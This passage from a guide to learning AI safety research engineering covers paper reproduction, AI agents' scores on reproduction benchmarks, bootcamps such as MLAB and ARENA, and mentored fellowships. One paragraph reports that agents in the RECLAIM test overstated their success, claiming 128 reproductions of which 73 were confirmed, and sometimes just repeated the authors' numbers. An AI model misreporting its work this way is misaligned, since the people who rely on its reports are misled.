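**Checking the new part alone.** Methods without a backward pass estimate the gradient from changes in the loss, as the check on w₂ did in the previous section, but they usually move all the parameters at once in a random direction. In the three-parameter network, the true gradient was (−3, −6, −3). Moving along (1, 1, 1) changes the loss at a rate of −12. The rates along (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) are −6, 0 and −6. Multiplying each direction by its rate and averaging the four results gives the true gradient, (−3, −6, −3). A learner can compare such an estimate with the gradient from `backward` in a few seconds,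 before training on satellite pictures.

**Varying the seeds.** The seed determines the random directions and which 16 pictures of each class the program trains on. Suppose five runs give 78.1, 80.3, 76.9, 79.6 and 77.6. Their average is 78.5, with a 95% interval of about 76.7 to 80.3, so the reproduction meets the first criterion. A learner who had made only one run might have reported a failure (at 76.9) or claimed to beat the paper (at 80.3).

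Learners should record every departure from the paper, which they can do in a simple table of what the paper specifies, what they did instead and why. The table should also include any differences between the paper and its released files. Salunkhe and colleagues found that the released files for seven papers in their collection stated a different setting from the paper.

**A reproduction is worth writing up even if it fails.** A useful report of a failure includes the criterion for success, the checks that passed and the explanations not yet ruled out. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for a public reproduction challenge, Hugging Face asks for a log organised by the paper's claims. The challenge rules allow a small substitute experiment only when the real one is unavailable or infeasible, and participants must label the substitute and explain why they couldn't run the real experiment.

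Failing to reproduce a paper is weak evidence that a learner lacks ability. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a researcher who, over a long effort, tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the authors' code and succeeded with 162 (64%).

Learners who want more exercises can use the dataset that Salunkhe and colleagues published, which gives a target and an estimate of GPU time for each of 100 papers. No estimate exceeds 96 hours on an H100. At their assumed price of $2 an hour, a 96-hour run would cost $192 and five seeds would cost $960, so beginners should choose cheaper papers. For alignment, the PaperBench benchmark includes *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 study of how preference training reduces toxic text. The marking scheme for this paper has 128 items, and one of the study's authors helped write it.

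### How well AI agents do it

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference by writing all the code from scratch, without access to the original code. Its marking schemes split the papers into 8,316 requirements, and an AI judge marks each one as passed or failed. The score is a weighted share of the requirements passed, so a score of 21% doesn't mean that an agent reproduced one paper in five.

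The best agent in the main test, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model. The 41.4% and 21.0% scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of papers. The o1 agent led at first but mostly stopped improving after an hour, while people started slowly and overtook it after a day.

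The highest PaperBench scores found for 2026 are higher than in 2025 but still low. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.5% for OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 and 33.7% for the paper's own system with GLM-5. Codex scored between 1.5% and 57% on individual papers, and 46% on the alignment paper. In the paper's system, several agents share a folder of plans, experiment records and diagnoses. Removing the folder lowered one version's score by 6.4 points, so written records seem to help agents much as they helped Rahtz. Comparisons with 2025 are approximate because a newer model did the marking.

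In RECLAIM, a test by Salunkhe and colleagues, an agent succeeds if it runs an experiment and obtains the number chosen from the paper, within a tolerance. The best agent for each kind of paper reproduced 41% of papers with code, data and weights, 27% of those that needed training, and 15% of those without code. To save money, Salunkhe and colleagues tested no Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so the strongest agents may do considerably better. Recent models get nearly everything right on CORE-Bench, an older test, but CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code is known to work.

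The agents' failures resemble a beginner's. In 63 of 400 attempts, the agent implemented the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that failed used only 29% of their computing budget on average. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method first checked the rebuilt part against a figure in the paper.

Agents were also poor judges of their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, but an AI auditor that examined the logs confirmed 73. One model claimed 43 and achieved 10, while the best model claimed 19 and achieved 27. In nine attempts, the agent mainly repeated a number from the authors' files. In another 76, it ran a faithful experiment but missed the target. Nobody had reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines, so it is unclear whether the agent, chance or the paper caused these misses.

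People working with agents have covered far more papers, with mixed results. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes the Hugging Face challenge of summer 2026, in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 as fully reproduced. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Someone then has to work out which team made the mistake, and running more agents doesn't settle that.

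### Its value as training and as evidence

Rerunning code that already works has lost most of its value as practice because agents do it well, though it is still a sensible way to spend the first hour of a larger project. Reimplementing a paper's method is better practice, provided that the learner writes the central part. An agent can install the libraries, download the data and draw the plots. It can also write its own version of the method separately, so that the learner can look for the cause of any difference between the two. This exercises skills that the agents in RECLAIM lacked, such as deciding what to check first and tracing a number to the run that produced it before accepting it.

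The evidence that any of this produces better researchers is mostly personal accounts. Ziegler, already a strong programmer, felt well prepared for his job but wished he had spent a little more time on concepts and mathematics. Rahtz's account is more informative about the limits, because he reports that he gained a benefit he wasn't looking for and didn't gain the one he was. His doubt makes sense, since someone reproducing a paper doesn't choose the question or the experiment. Extending a paper leaves at least part of that choice to the learner.

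A repository that reproduces a paper's numbers is weaker evidence for employers than it was in 2022, when DeepMind used paper reproduction as its rough test for engineers, because an agent may now have written all of it. In the adverts described earlier, no employer asks for a reproduction. A dated log of wrong guesses and the checks that ruled them out is harder to fake convincingly, and it prepares the learner to explain each choice in an interview.

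A reproduction is also more persuasive if it tells other researchers something new. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests replicating a safety paper, changing one variable and posting the findings on a forum such as LessWrong, which it considers a genuine research contribution. For more ambitious work, NeurIPS invites reproductions in a 2026 call for papers, including careful confirmations of earlier results and studies that use AI tools. If a learner finds that a published effect disappears with a different seed, and the authors confirm it, the learner also gets to know researchers in the field. Those contacts may help more than the repository in finding a job, because hiring managers rely heavily on people they know.

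## Courses and bootcamps

Someone who rebuilds models or reproduces papers alone has to choose each exercise, find every mistake and decide when to move on. Teachers do most of this in a **bootcamp**, a full-time course of a few weeks built around coding exercises. The best-known bootcamps in AI safety descend from a course that the research group Redwood Research first ran in Berkeley in January 2022.

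### How a coding bootcamp works

In a typical exercise, participants get a function's name and a description of its inputs and outputs, and they write the function's code. A test then compares the function's output with that of a correct version. For attention, the test might pass the same random tensor to both versions and require the outputs to match to four decimal places. A participant who applies the causal mask after the softmax finds out within a second, whereas the same mistake in a research project could waste weeks of work.

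However, a test covers only the cases its author thought of. The squared-error function from the forum thread about sines would pass a test where the predictions and targets are plain lists of 64 numbers, because it goes wrong only when one of them has a second dimension.

Participants usually work in pairs at one screen. One types while the other follows, asks questions and looks things up, and then they swap. At ARENA, a London bootcamp that grew out of Redwood's, participants fill in a two-minute form every evening, and an algorithm uses their answers to pair people who work well together. Many participants in summer 2026 called pair programming the most valuable part of the course, but the group disagreed about it more than about anything else.

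Teaching assistants help pairs that get stuck, and ARENA's participants can ask for one through a chat program. The day starts with a lecture, and some evenings have a guest speaker. Participants spend the last week on a capstone project, working on a question they choose themselves.

### Redwood's MLAB

Redwood called its course the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* lists what the 28 participants in the first run worked on:

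| Stage | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Array programming in PyTorch |
| Week 1 | A renderer, which turns a description of a scene into a picture; the image classifier ResNet; several optimisers; a small copy of PyTorch, including the backward pass |
| Week 2 | The language models BERT and GPT-2; fine-tuning both; interpretability; training on several GPUs |
| Week 3 | Splitting one model across GPUs; reinforcement learning, including on language models; more interpretability |
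| Week 4 (optional) | Final projects and question sessions with alignment researchers |

Building BERT before GPT-2 makes sense. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so its attention needs no causal mask. Participants could get BERT working, check it by loading the published weights, and then add the mask for GPT-2.

The course covered three ways to train on several GPUs. In data parallelism, every GPU holds the whole model and processes different examples, and the GPUs average their gradients. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the layers and passes its activations to the next. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. In GPT-2 Small's feed-forward layer, each of two GPUs can compute 1,536 of the 3,072 intermediate numbers and multiply them by its half of the second matrix. Adding the two resulting lists of 768 partial sums gives the layer's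 output. If both GPUs also add the bias, the output contains it twice, but the program still runs. Comparing the result with that of a single GPU reveals the mistake.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood had learners write small implementations instead of implementing whole papers because they would get feedback much sooner. Rahtz's eight months on one paper, described in the previous section, illustrate the delay he wanted to avoid. He also left most alignment topics out of the main curriculum, which surprised many participants. He thought that alignment research on ML systems required basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people could learn the systems first and apply the knowledge to alignment later.

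Redwood wanted strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics for the course, and it scheduled about eight hours of pair programming a day, five or six days a week. It did not expect everyone to finish, and preferred that participants understand the material deeply.

Redwood Research hired three of the participants and three of the teaching assistants, and offered a job to another participant. That is a lot, given that about two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start a job immediately. But Redwood had also watched these people program for weeks, and hiring managers told MATS that they trust this kind of evidence most. Redwood may have hired them as much because of this contact as because of what the course taught them. Redwood ran MLAB again in August 2022 and has no plans for a third run.

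### What ARENA kept, dropped and added

The curriculum of ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) combined MLAB's curriculum, Jacob Hilton's self-study curriculum and feedback from a first run with five full-time participants, according to O'Rourke and McDougall's *ARENA 2.0*. The second run, in 2023, lasted six weeks. It had five days of basics, eight on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning and four on "training at scale", which covered GPUs and parallel training. Projects followed.

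ARENA then dropped training at scale as a separate chapter and planned to move its most important parts elsewhere. Participants had given the chapter a median of 5 out of 10 for structure, compared with 9 for the interpretability chapter. Those who had come to learn about large-scale training or RLHF wanted to build things from first principles, but the exercises relied on existing libraries that hid the details. The organisers also thought they had tested the later chapters on too few people beforehand.

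They already saw evaluations as a good fit for a coding course, since the work includes writing agent software and prompting models. They held back because they wanted to work with experts first, and because good public teaching material on any of these topics might also help people make AI systems more capable. By the fourth run, evaluations had their own week, according to ARENA's report on that run. For the sixth, in autumn 2025, ARENA rebuilt its agent exercises with Inspect, the open-source tool that Apollo Research advises applicants to practise with.

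ARENA made its largest expansion in early 2026, explaining that safety techniques can go out of date within months. The reinforcement-learning week gained material on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, so nobody has to train a reward model. The evaluations week gained AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its users. The interpretability week gained linear probes and two newer techniques.

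ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, also wrote a chapter on alignment science, with five sets of exercises that take a day or two each. One covers emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly more generally. Another covers investigator agents, AI systems that probe other models for problems.

ARENA has therefore moved away from Shlegeris's plan of teaching general ML skills first and alignment later. Participants get closer to current research, but the course has shrunk from six weeks in 2023 to five while its content has grown. In summer 2026, some participants reported getting through only about half of the interpretability material, and some of the new alignment-science sets were too long to finish comfortably in a day.

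### ARENA 8.0 in numbers

ARENA's eighth run took place from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It had an optional week on neural-network basics, a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and a project week. ARENA received 571 applications and selected participants by application form, coding test and interview. Its report gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35, but only 35 fits its other figures, since eight people could not attend and 27 started. Of those 27, 26 finished.

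Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. They rated their own skills from 1 to 10 before the first day and again on the last:

| Skill | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Building a one-layer transformer from scratch | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Identifying circuits in a model | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Reinforcement learning in general | 3.0 | 6.0 |
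| Building a PPO agent | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Implementing RLHF, given a working PPO program | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Evaluations in general | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Designing an evaluation | 5.0 | 8.1 |

Ratings of single tasks were higher at the end than ratings of whole subjects, probably because a week on a subject also shows people how much they have left to learn. The task ratings are easier to believe, because someone who has just built a one-layer transformer has good reason to expect to manage it again. Sixteen of the 26 gave themselves full marks for that task.

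ARENA also asked how long participants would have needed to reach the same level alone. Their estimates came to 9.6 weeks for material that the course covers in four. The three latest runs gave similar totals:

| Weeks of self-study, by topic | 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 7.0 (early 2026) | 8.0 (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
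| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **10.8** | **9.4** | **9.6** |

If the estimates are right, the course saves little time on evaluations and more than two weeks on reinforcement learning. The difference is plausible because broken reinforcement-learning code tends to fail silently, and a teaching assistant who has seen the fault before can save a student days. The estimate for interpretability fell by about a third between the sixth run and the eighth. The estimate for reinforcement learning did not fall, but it should have if better AI tutors were the cause.

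### How far to trust the figures

All these numbers are participants' opinions. Nobody tested them before and after the course or followed a similar group that didn't take it. Capable people who spend five weeks on a subject will almost certainly improve somewhat, so the ratings can't show how much the teaching added.

People's standards also change as they learn. If someone rates themselves 4 at the start and 7 at the end, but by then thinks they really started at 2, the survey records a gain of 3 points instead of 5. Some participants in the sixth run pointed this out, so ARENA began asking people whether their first ratings had been accurate. After the seventh run, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated, underestimated and correctly judged themselves. After the eighth, most thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves,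 and two thought they had overestimated. If those who thought they had underestimated themselves are right, the average gains are somewhat too large.

The comparison between runs shows how loose the scale is:

| | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants who finished | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| PyTorch, before and after | 5.1 → 7.1 | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
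| Building a DQN agent, before and after | 4.2 → 7.6 | 6.1 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.9 |
| Overall enjoyment | 8.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 |

ARENA's 2026 summer group came from its largest applicant pool yet and had the most academic experience of any group, but it rated itself lowest at the start. ARENA suspects that doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of their gaps. If so, the ratings partly reflect modesty and can't be used to tell which group knew more.

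The self-study estimates also have problems. Participants had not tried to learn the material alone, they may have assumed different weekly hours, and they had just given up a month for the course, which gave them a reason to believe it saved them time.

The career results are weaker evidence of the course's effect than they first appear. In the eighth run, six participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, which ARENA counts among its "exceptional" outcomes, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them because they were at ARENA. Those two cases are a better measure of what the course changed within five weeks, though some effects take longer to appear. In the sixth run, four people had confirmed offers, some possibly to continue existing work. In the seventh, four were in hiring processes, one as a direct result of the course.

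In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants after about six months and to find measures of success other than self-reports. The 2026 reports still rely on surveys from the start and end of the course. O'Rourke and McDougall's report does have one early record of alumni outcomes, in McDougall's reply to a reader who objected that ARENA might simply be training people to make AI more capable. He wrote that the course selects people who already care about alignment, and that all five full-time participants in the first run had gone on to work he was excited about, such as internships and funded research. A former participant then wrote that they might well take a capabilities job because they couldn't get funding for alignment work. Skill ratings don't measure whether participants go on to work on alignment or capabilities.

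ARENA could fill its places by lottery from twice as many qualified applicants, then six months later ask both those admitted and those not admitted to repair the same broken PPO program. With 30 people in each group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × √(2/30), or about 0.7 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly the gap Shen and Tamkin found between people with and without an AI assistant. Pooling three runs would lower the detectable difference to about 0.4 standard deviations. Some people who lost the lottery would take another course, which would make the difference harder to detect, but the result would still be better evidence than another survey.

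### Saturdays, two weeks in Oxford, or alone

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, teaches part of ARENA's curriculum on 14 Saturdays to people with jobs or studies who can't spend five weeks in London. Its first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, with one teaching assistant who worked remotely. TARA accepted 21 of 46 applicants without interviewing them. Each participant paid a bond of A$150 and got A$165 back for attending at least ten Saturdays and completing a project.

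Nineteen people finished TARA. Except during the project phase, they studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week in addition to the Saturday sessions. Covering all of ARENA at this pace would have taken 25 weeks, so TARA left out reinforcement learning, which several participants wished it had included. Participants worked in pairs that changed every week, and differences in skill between partners sometimes held people back.

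The 2025 course cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. It would cost more elsewhere, because the venues were free and, as TARA notes, other grants covered some of the organisers' pay. Broeren (2026), in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, advertised for teachers for TARA's second round of 2026 at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. One such teacher would cost about A$14,600 over 14 weeks, more than three-quarters of the cost of the entire 2025 course. However, a teacher can serve more than the 21 people on that course, and TARA has grown since then, with Kyriacos (2026) reporting about 75 accepted participants in six cities for the first round of 2026.

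TARA has published the more useful career figure. Of the 15 graduates from 2025 whom it tracked, nine had a fellowship or job in AI safety within a year. There were 19 graduates in total, so the true share is between 47% (if none of the other four found a position) and 68% (if all four did). This is encouraging because TARA was far less selective than ARENA, but people who give up 14 Saturdays are unusually motivated, and some might have found a position without the course.

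ARBOx, run by the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), compresses the curriculum into two full-time weeks. According to OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2*, participants would build GPT-2 Small, learn interpretability techniques, study RLHF and replicate a paper or two, and they needed only basic linear algebra, Python and knowledge of AI safety. In 2025, the course included lunch and accommodation for people from outside Oxford, according to OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) gives the dates of the fourth run as 28 June to 10 July. Two weeks is too short to practise much of this, so the course suits people who want to find out whether they like the work.

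Anyone can also use ARENA's exercises alone, on a free website.

| Route | Time | Cost to the learner | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 8.0 | 4 or 5 weeks, full-time | Time away from work; ARENA covers housing | 26 of 27 |
| TARA, 2025 | 14 Saturdays and some weekday study | A refundable bond | 19 of 21 |
| ARBOx | 2 weeks, full-time | Time away from work; room and lunch included in 2025 | – |
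| ARENA's materials alone | 9.6 weeks, by participants' estimate | Computing time | 42%, by TARA graduates' estimate |

The last figure, 42%, comes from TARA's final survey, in which graduates estimated their chances of completing ARENA's curriculum without the weekly sessions. Nine of the 19 put their chances at 30% or lower. Comparing the 42% with TARA's completion rate of 90% overstates the course's benefit, because its graduates did not have to finish every exercise and did not cover the reinforcement-learning chapter.

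### What to practise when an agent can pass the tests

Coding agents are at their best on exercises with automatic tests, so completing a set of them no longer shows that the participant can program. The exercises are valuable for what the participant can explain afterwards. In a bootcamp, participants find it harder to have an agent write the central function when a partner asks them why a line is there.

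When ARENA asked the summer 2026 group what to add, agentic coding workflows were among the most frequent requests. This is sensible, since Apollo expects applicants to use agentic coding tools daily. ARENA's published ratings don't cover the complementary skill of finding faults in code written by another person or an agent.

The evaluations week covers skills that are hard to learn from automatic tests. Participants thought they could have learned the material alone in 1.3 weeks, but they also complained of less immediate feedback. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including baselines and statistical significance. They may have based their time estimates on the simple code and overlooked the judgement involved, which no automatic test can check. A self-studier who finds these exercises easy should therefore show an evaluation to someone experienced before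 trusting it.

### Structure or speed

One ARENA 8.0 participant wrote that they had not learned the material that much faster than they would have by self-study, and said the main benefit was the "structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another participant doubted that they would have learned even a tenth of it alone. Lester, who helped select participants for ARBOx and evaluate the course, thinks much of its value comes from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which are hard to get from doing the same exercises at home. He has an interest in the course's success, but praising the teaching would serve that interest better.

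ARENA's surveys give mixed evidence on whether skills are the main benefit. Asked for the most valuable thing they had gained, the summer 2026 participants mentioned ML skills and knowledge 18 times, connections 12 times and confidence five times. The autumn 2025 participants mentioned connections 14 times, confidence 13 times and skills 11 times. Because the question was about what participants had gained, few would think to answer that the timetable had kept them working.

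If TARA's estimates are right, 42 of 100 people would finish alone and 90 would finish with a course, so 48 would finish only because of the course and the other 42 would just finish sooner. These numbers are too rough to take literally, but the participant's view holds unless the true chance of finishing alone is much higher than the graduates thought. The graduates had just experienced how much work the material takes, so they could judge this better than most beginners.

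Daniel Ziegler's six weeks of study with a housemate suggest that people can also get structure without a formal program. Two people can get much of what TARA provides by meeting every Saturday, working through one ARENA day at a time and promising to present a project on a fixed date. They lack contact with working researchers and a teaching assistant, though an AI model can partly replace the assistant if they ask it to explain errors instead of fixing them. Someone who has kept up such a routine for a month gains less from a bootcamp's timetable, so the main reason to attend one is the people there.

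## Small research projects, mentors and when to start

Bootcamps schedule when participants start their own projects, but people who study alone have to decide for themselves. Experienced people disagree about how much preparation a first project needs. Some recommend working up from programming to original experiments over a year or more. Others recommend learning the minimum in a month and then starting on small research projects, even bad ones.

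### Seven levels

Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022) sets out the longer route as a series of levels, each with goals that a learner can check.

| Level | Main goals |
|---|---|
| 1. AI safety fundamentals | Complete an introductory reading group; decide how convincing the arguments about AI risk are |
| 2. Software engineering | Solve basic problems in Python; use Git, the command line and unit tests |
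| 3. Machine learning | Learn the linear algebra and calculus behind it; train a simple network on a standard task |
| 4. Deep learning | Write automatic differentiation and gradient descent from scratch; finish one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each |
| 5. Transformers | Build BERT or GPT-2 and check it against published weights; fine-tune an existing model |
| 6. Reimplementing papers | Rebuild the main contribution of at least five papers and test their key results |
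| 7. Original experiments | Write down at least five research questions; do safety research and share the results |

Mukobi estimates that each level takes at least 100 to 200 hours of focused work, or 700 to 1,400 hours in total. Someone with ten hours a week would need 16 to 32 months. About half the time goes into reading and watching lectures, mostly at the lower levels, and the other half into building things.

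The estimate for level 6 is probably too low. If half of the estimated hours go into building, each of the five papers gets 10 to 20 hours. One reader objected that DeepMind's rough test for engineers, described earlier, allowed a few hundred hours for a single paper. At 200 hours each, five papers would take 1,000 hours.

Mukobi was not yet a research engineer when he wrote his guide, and he had not taken all the steps himself. He drew on other career guides and on conversations with people at most of the organisations that did empirical safety research. He calls the division into levels "kind of fake" and advises people to go back and forth between them. People can work on Level 1 alongside everything else. A reader who hires engineers would have put Level 1 fourth or fifth, because new staff pick up the safety arguments more easily than the coding.

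### A month of basics, then projects

Neel Nanda, whose list of interpretability techniques appears earlier, recommends spending at most one month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics. In his plan, learners then spend two to four weeks on **mini-projects**, which are practice research projects that take one to five days and that they expect to throw away. After that, they work in sprints of one to two weeks, and at the end of each sprint they switch to another project unless the current one is going very well.

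The two plans are closer than their totals make them look, partly because Nanda assumes that learners already know Python and introductory machine learning, which is roughly what Mukobi's levels 2 and 3 cover. From that point, Mukobi's route takes 300 to 600 hours to reach original experiments, and Nanda's takes up to 200. Several of Nanda's suggested first projects also begin by replicating a published result, much like Mukobi's level 6. The two still disagree about whether a learner should replicate five papers before trying anything new or start experimenting with the first.

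Mukobi later moved towards the shorter route himself. In 2024 he warned people against studying too much and recommended one or two classes, followed by many manageable projects with good collaborators or a mentor.

### Fast and slow feedback

Nanda argues that people should start early because they learn a skill by trying something and finding out whether it worked, and research skills differ greatly in how long this takes.

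| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Planning and writing experiments; running and debugging them; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction; spotting a bad idea without first doing the project |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

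A learner who works 40 hours a week and finishes one experiment an hour would have 120 results to learn from after three weeks. If all 120 experiments addressed one question the learner chose, they would provide only one test of how well the learner chooses questions. If the project fails, that test is hard to interpret, because a beginner can't easily tell whether the idea or the experiments were bad. Someone who already runs experiments competently can more often rule out bad experiments.

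Nanda therefore tells beginners to practise the fast skills first and to "cheat" on the slow ones by taking a question from a mentor or extending a paper. He advises them not to worry about research taste yet.

This argument is weakened by the fact that fast feedback can be wrong, for example when a program has a silent bug. Nanda partly allows for this by counting the ability to spot subtle bugs and misleading results among the slower skills. But then the 120 results teach the learner less than they seem to, unless the learner includes checks with known answers.

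Coding agents raise another problem, because they now have most of the skills on which learners get the fastest feedback. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments without trouble but failed at choosing a direction and abandoning it. A learner who only practises writing and running experiments is therefore practising what agents do best. But agents also speed up feedback on the slower skills. If an agent cuts the coding for an experiment from a day to an hour, the learner can decide what to try next several times a day. Nanda suggests learning from these decisions by writing down the reason for each experiment and checking later whether it was a good one. He also recommends reimplementing key experiments by hand before publishing if an AI model wrote most of the code.

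### Rules for a mini-project

Nanda divides research into finding an idea, exploring it, testing a hypothesis and writing up the result. Mini-projects are for practising exploration and testing.

While exploring, learners try to gain as much information per hour as they can, and they don't need a plan. If they have learned nothing in two hours, they should change their approach. After two or three dead ends, they can pick another problem. When stuck, they can read the model's outputs, vary the prompt, or set a timer for five minutes and list possible explanations. Before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, they should look for a faster way to get the information.

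The two-hour limit is Nanda's judgement, and it suits experiments that take minutes. Someone who followed it with runs that take ten hours, as Rahtz's did, would have to abandon every approach before seeing a result. For the longer projects that follow, Nanda suggests changing approach after about five hours without learning anything, and seriously considering another project after two days.

Once learners have a hypothesis, they list ways it could be false and design experiments to test them. When the project ends, they spend at least an hour on a **post-mortem**, reviewing what they tried, what worked, what mistakes they made and what they will do differently.

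### Three days on one question

Suppose a learner has read about probes that distinguish true statements from false ones, and wants to use the same method to test whether a small language model's activations, recorded before it answers an addition problem, predict whether the answer will be right. The numbers below are invented.

| Time | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 3 hours | Have the model add 2,000 pairs of numbers; read 50 answers | The marking program rejects "12,043" because of the comma, so the learner corrects it |
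| Day 1, 4 hours | Save the activations just before each answer; train a probe on 1,500 sums and test it on 500 | 83% accuracy, against 60% for always guessing "right" |
| Day 2, 1 hour | List other explanations and test the simplest | A rule that only counts digits reaches 82% |
| Day 2, 4 hours | Train and test a new probe on 1,000 four-digit sums | 56% accuracy, against 55% for always guessing "wrong" |
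| Day 2, 2 hours | Try the model's other layers | The best of 12 layers reaches 58%, so the learner stops |
| Day 3, 2 hours | Train the same kind of probe to predict which of the two numbers is larger | 94% accuracy |
| Day 3, 2 hours | Write a one-page note and the post-mortem | – |

The first result, 83%, is far above 60%, but the probe may have learned nothing except how long the numbers are. The sums have two to five digits, with equal numbers of each length. (The learner left out one-digit sums because there are only 100, so the same ones would have appeared in both training and testing.) The model gets 98% of the two-digit sums right, 85% of the three-digit ones, 45% of the four-digit ones and 12% of the five-digit ones, which averages 60%. A rule that predicts "right" for up to three digits and "wrong" for more is therefore correct in 98%, 85%, 55% and 88% of cases, or about 82% overall.

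With only four-digit sums, this explanation no longer applies, and the probe barely beats guessing. With 400 test sums, the 95% interval around its 56% accuracy runs from about 51% to 61%, which includes the 55% for guessing. The 58% in another layer is also weak evidence, because the standard error is about 2.5 points and the best of 12 useless probes would beat guessing by about 4 points by chance if their errors were independent.

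The probe for the larger number shows that the code can find information that is there, which matters because a hook on the wrong tensor would also have produced a negative result. The learner can report that, in this model, the probes found no sign of a coming mistake beyond what the length of the sum already predicts. A weak signal may still exist, since the interval extends to 6 points above guessing.

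In the post-mortem, the learner notices that testing the digit rule took ten minutes and would have been just as easy on the first afternoon. From now on, they will check what the input alone predicts before training a probe. They also decide to drop the question, because nothing in the results suggests a better version of it.

An agent could write this code in an hour or two and might suggest the digit rule if asked for other explanations. The learner still has to distrust the 83% and give up the original claim.

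### What a mentor adds

A mentor can supply most of the slow skills. According to Nanda, a mentor can suggest questions, help choose the next experiment, point out earlier work and standard baselines, look for flaws in the results, and press the learner to abandon a project that isn't working. When he began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. A mentor can also recommend the learner to employers, who rely heavily on such references.

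Learners can use meetings with a mentor to train their judgement. Nanda suggests that they write down their questions beforehand, predict the mentor's answers and ask about every surprise. They can also rate their research ideas out of ten, have the mentor do the same, and discuss the largest differences. They then get feedback in a week instead of months, but they learn what the mentor thinks, which may differ from what would have worked. Someone without a mentor can read a paper's introduction, predict the methods and results, and check those predictions against the rest of the paper.

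Nanda advises people looking for a mentor to write to a paper's first author, who has more time than the well-known researchers at the end of the author list. A request to talk about the paper is more likely to succeed than a request for supervision, especially if it links to a small result that builds on the paper, such as one from a mini-project.

### How mentored fellowships work

In a **mentored fellowship**, a junior researcher spends a few months on a project under an experienced one. MATS is running a ten-week programme from 28 September to 4 December 2026, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Each fellow receives $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and housing, meals and travel. Halfway through, MATS expects a report on the danger the project addresses, how the work would reduce it, and what the fellow will produce. Fellows finish with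 a research output, which in past programmes they presented at a symposium. Those who show promise as independent researchers can apply for an extension.

SPAR is remote, allows part-time work and pays no stipend, so it can take more people than MATS. One of its cohorts had about 300 participants when MATS had around a third as many. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists SPAR among programmes for a first mentored project. It puts MATS, Anthropic Fellows, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship and Astra at the next stage, which is more competitive and usually full-time. Its author sorted the programmes with Claude's help and calls the result somewhat "vibes based", but the order is sensible for someone deciding where to apply first.

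MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis, tracks 2,203 applications for summer 2026. Language models screened and then scored the applications, after which 804 people could apply to individual mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants. On the empirical track, 107 of 1,683 applicants received offers, or 6.4%. Pivotal, which runs a smaller research and policy fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants.

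For empirical research, the second round weighted the scores like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical score, or 17.5% of the total score, came from ML engineering. Software engineering made up 30% of the technical score and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

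A mathematician's research score of 9 out of 10 in a distant field counts as 5.4. Improving their ML engineering score from 3 to 6 would add 0.5 points to their total, while directly relevant research with a score of only 7 would add 0.8. By this formula, a small project in the right field can help an application more than a large improvement in coding, which is a reason to start research early. But the programme used the formula only to choose which applicants reached the mentors, and a later programme may use a different one.

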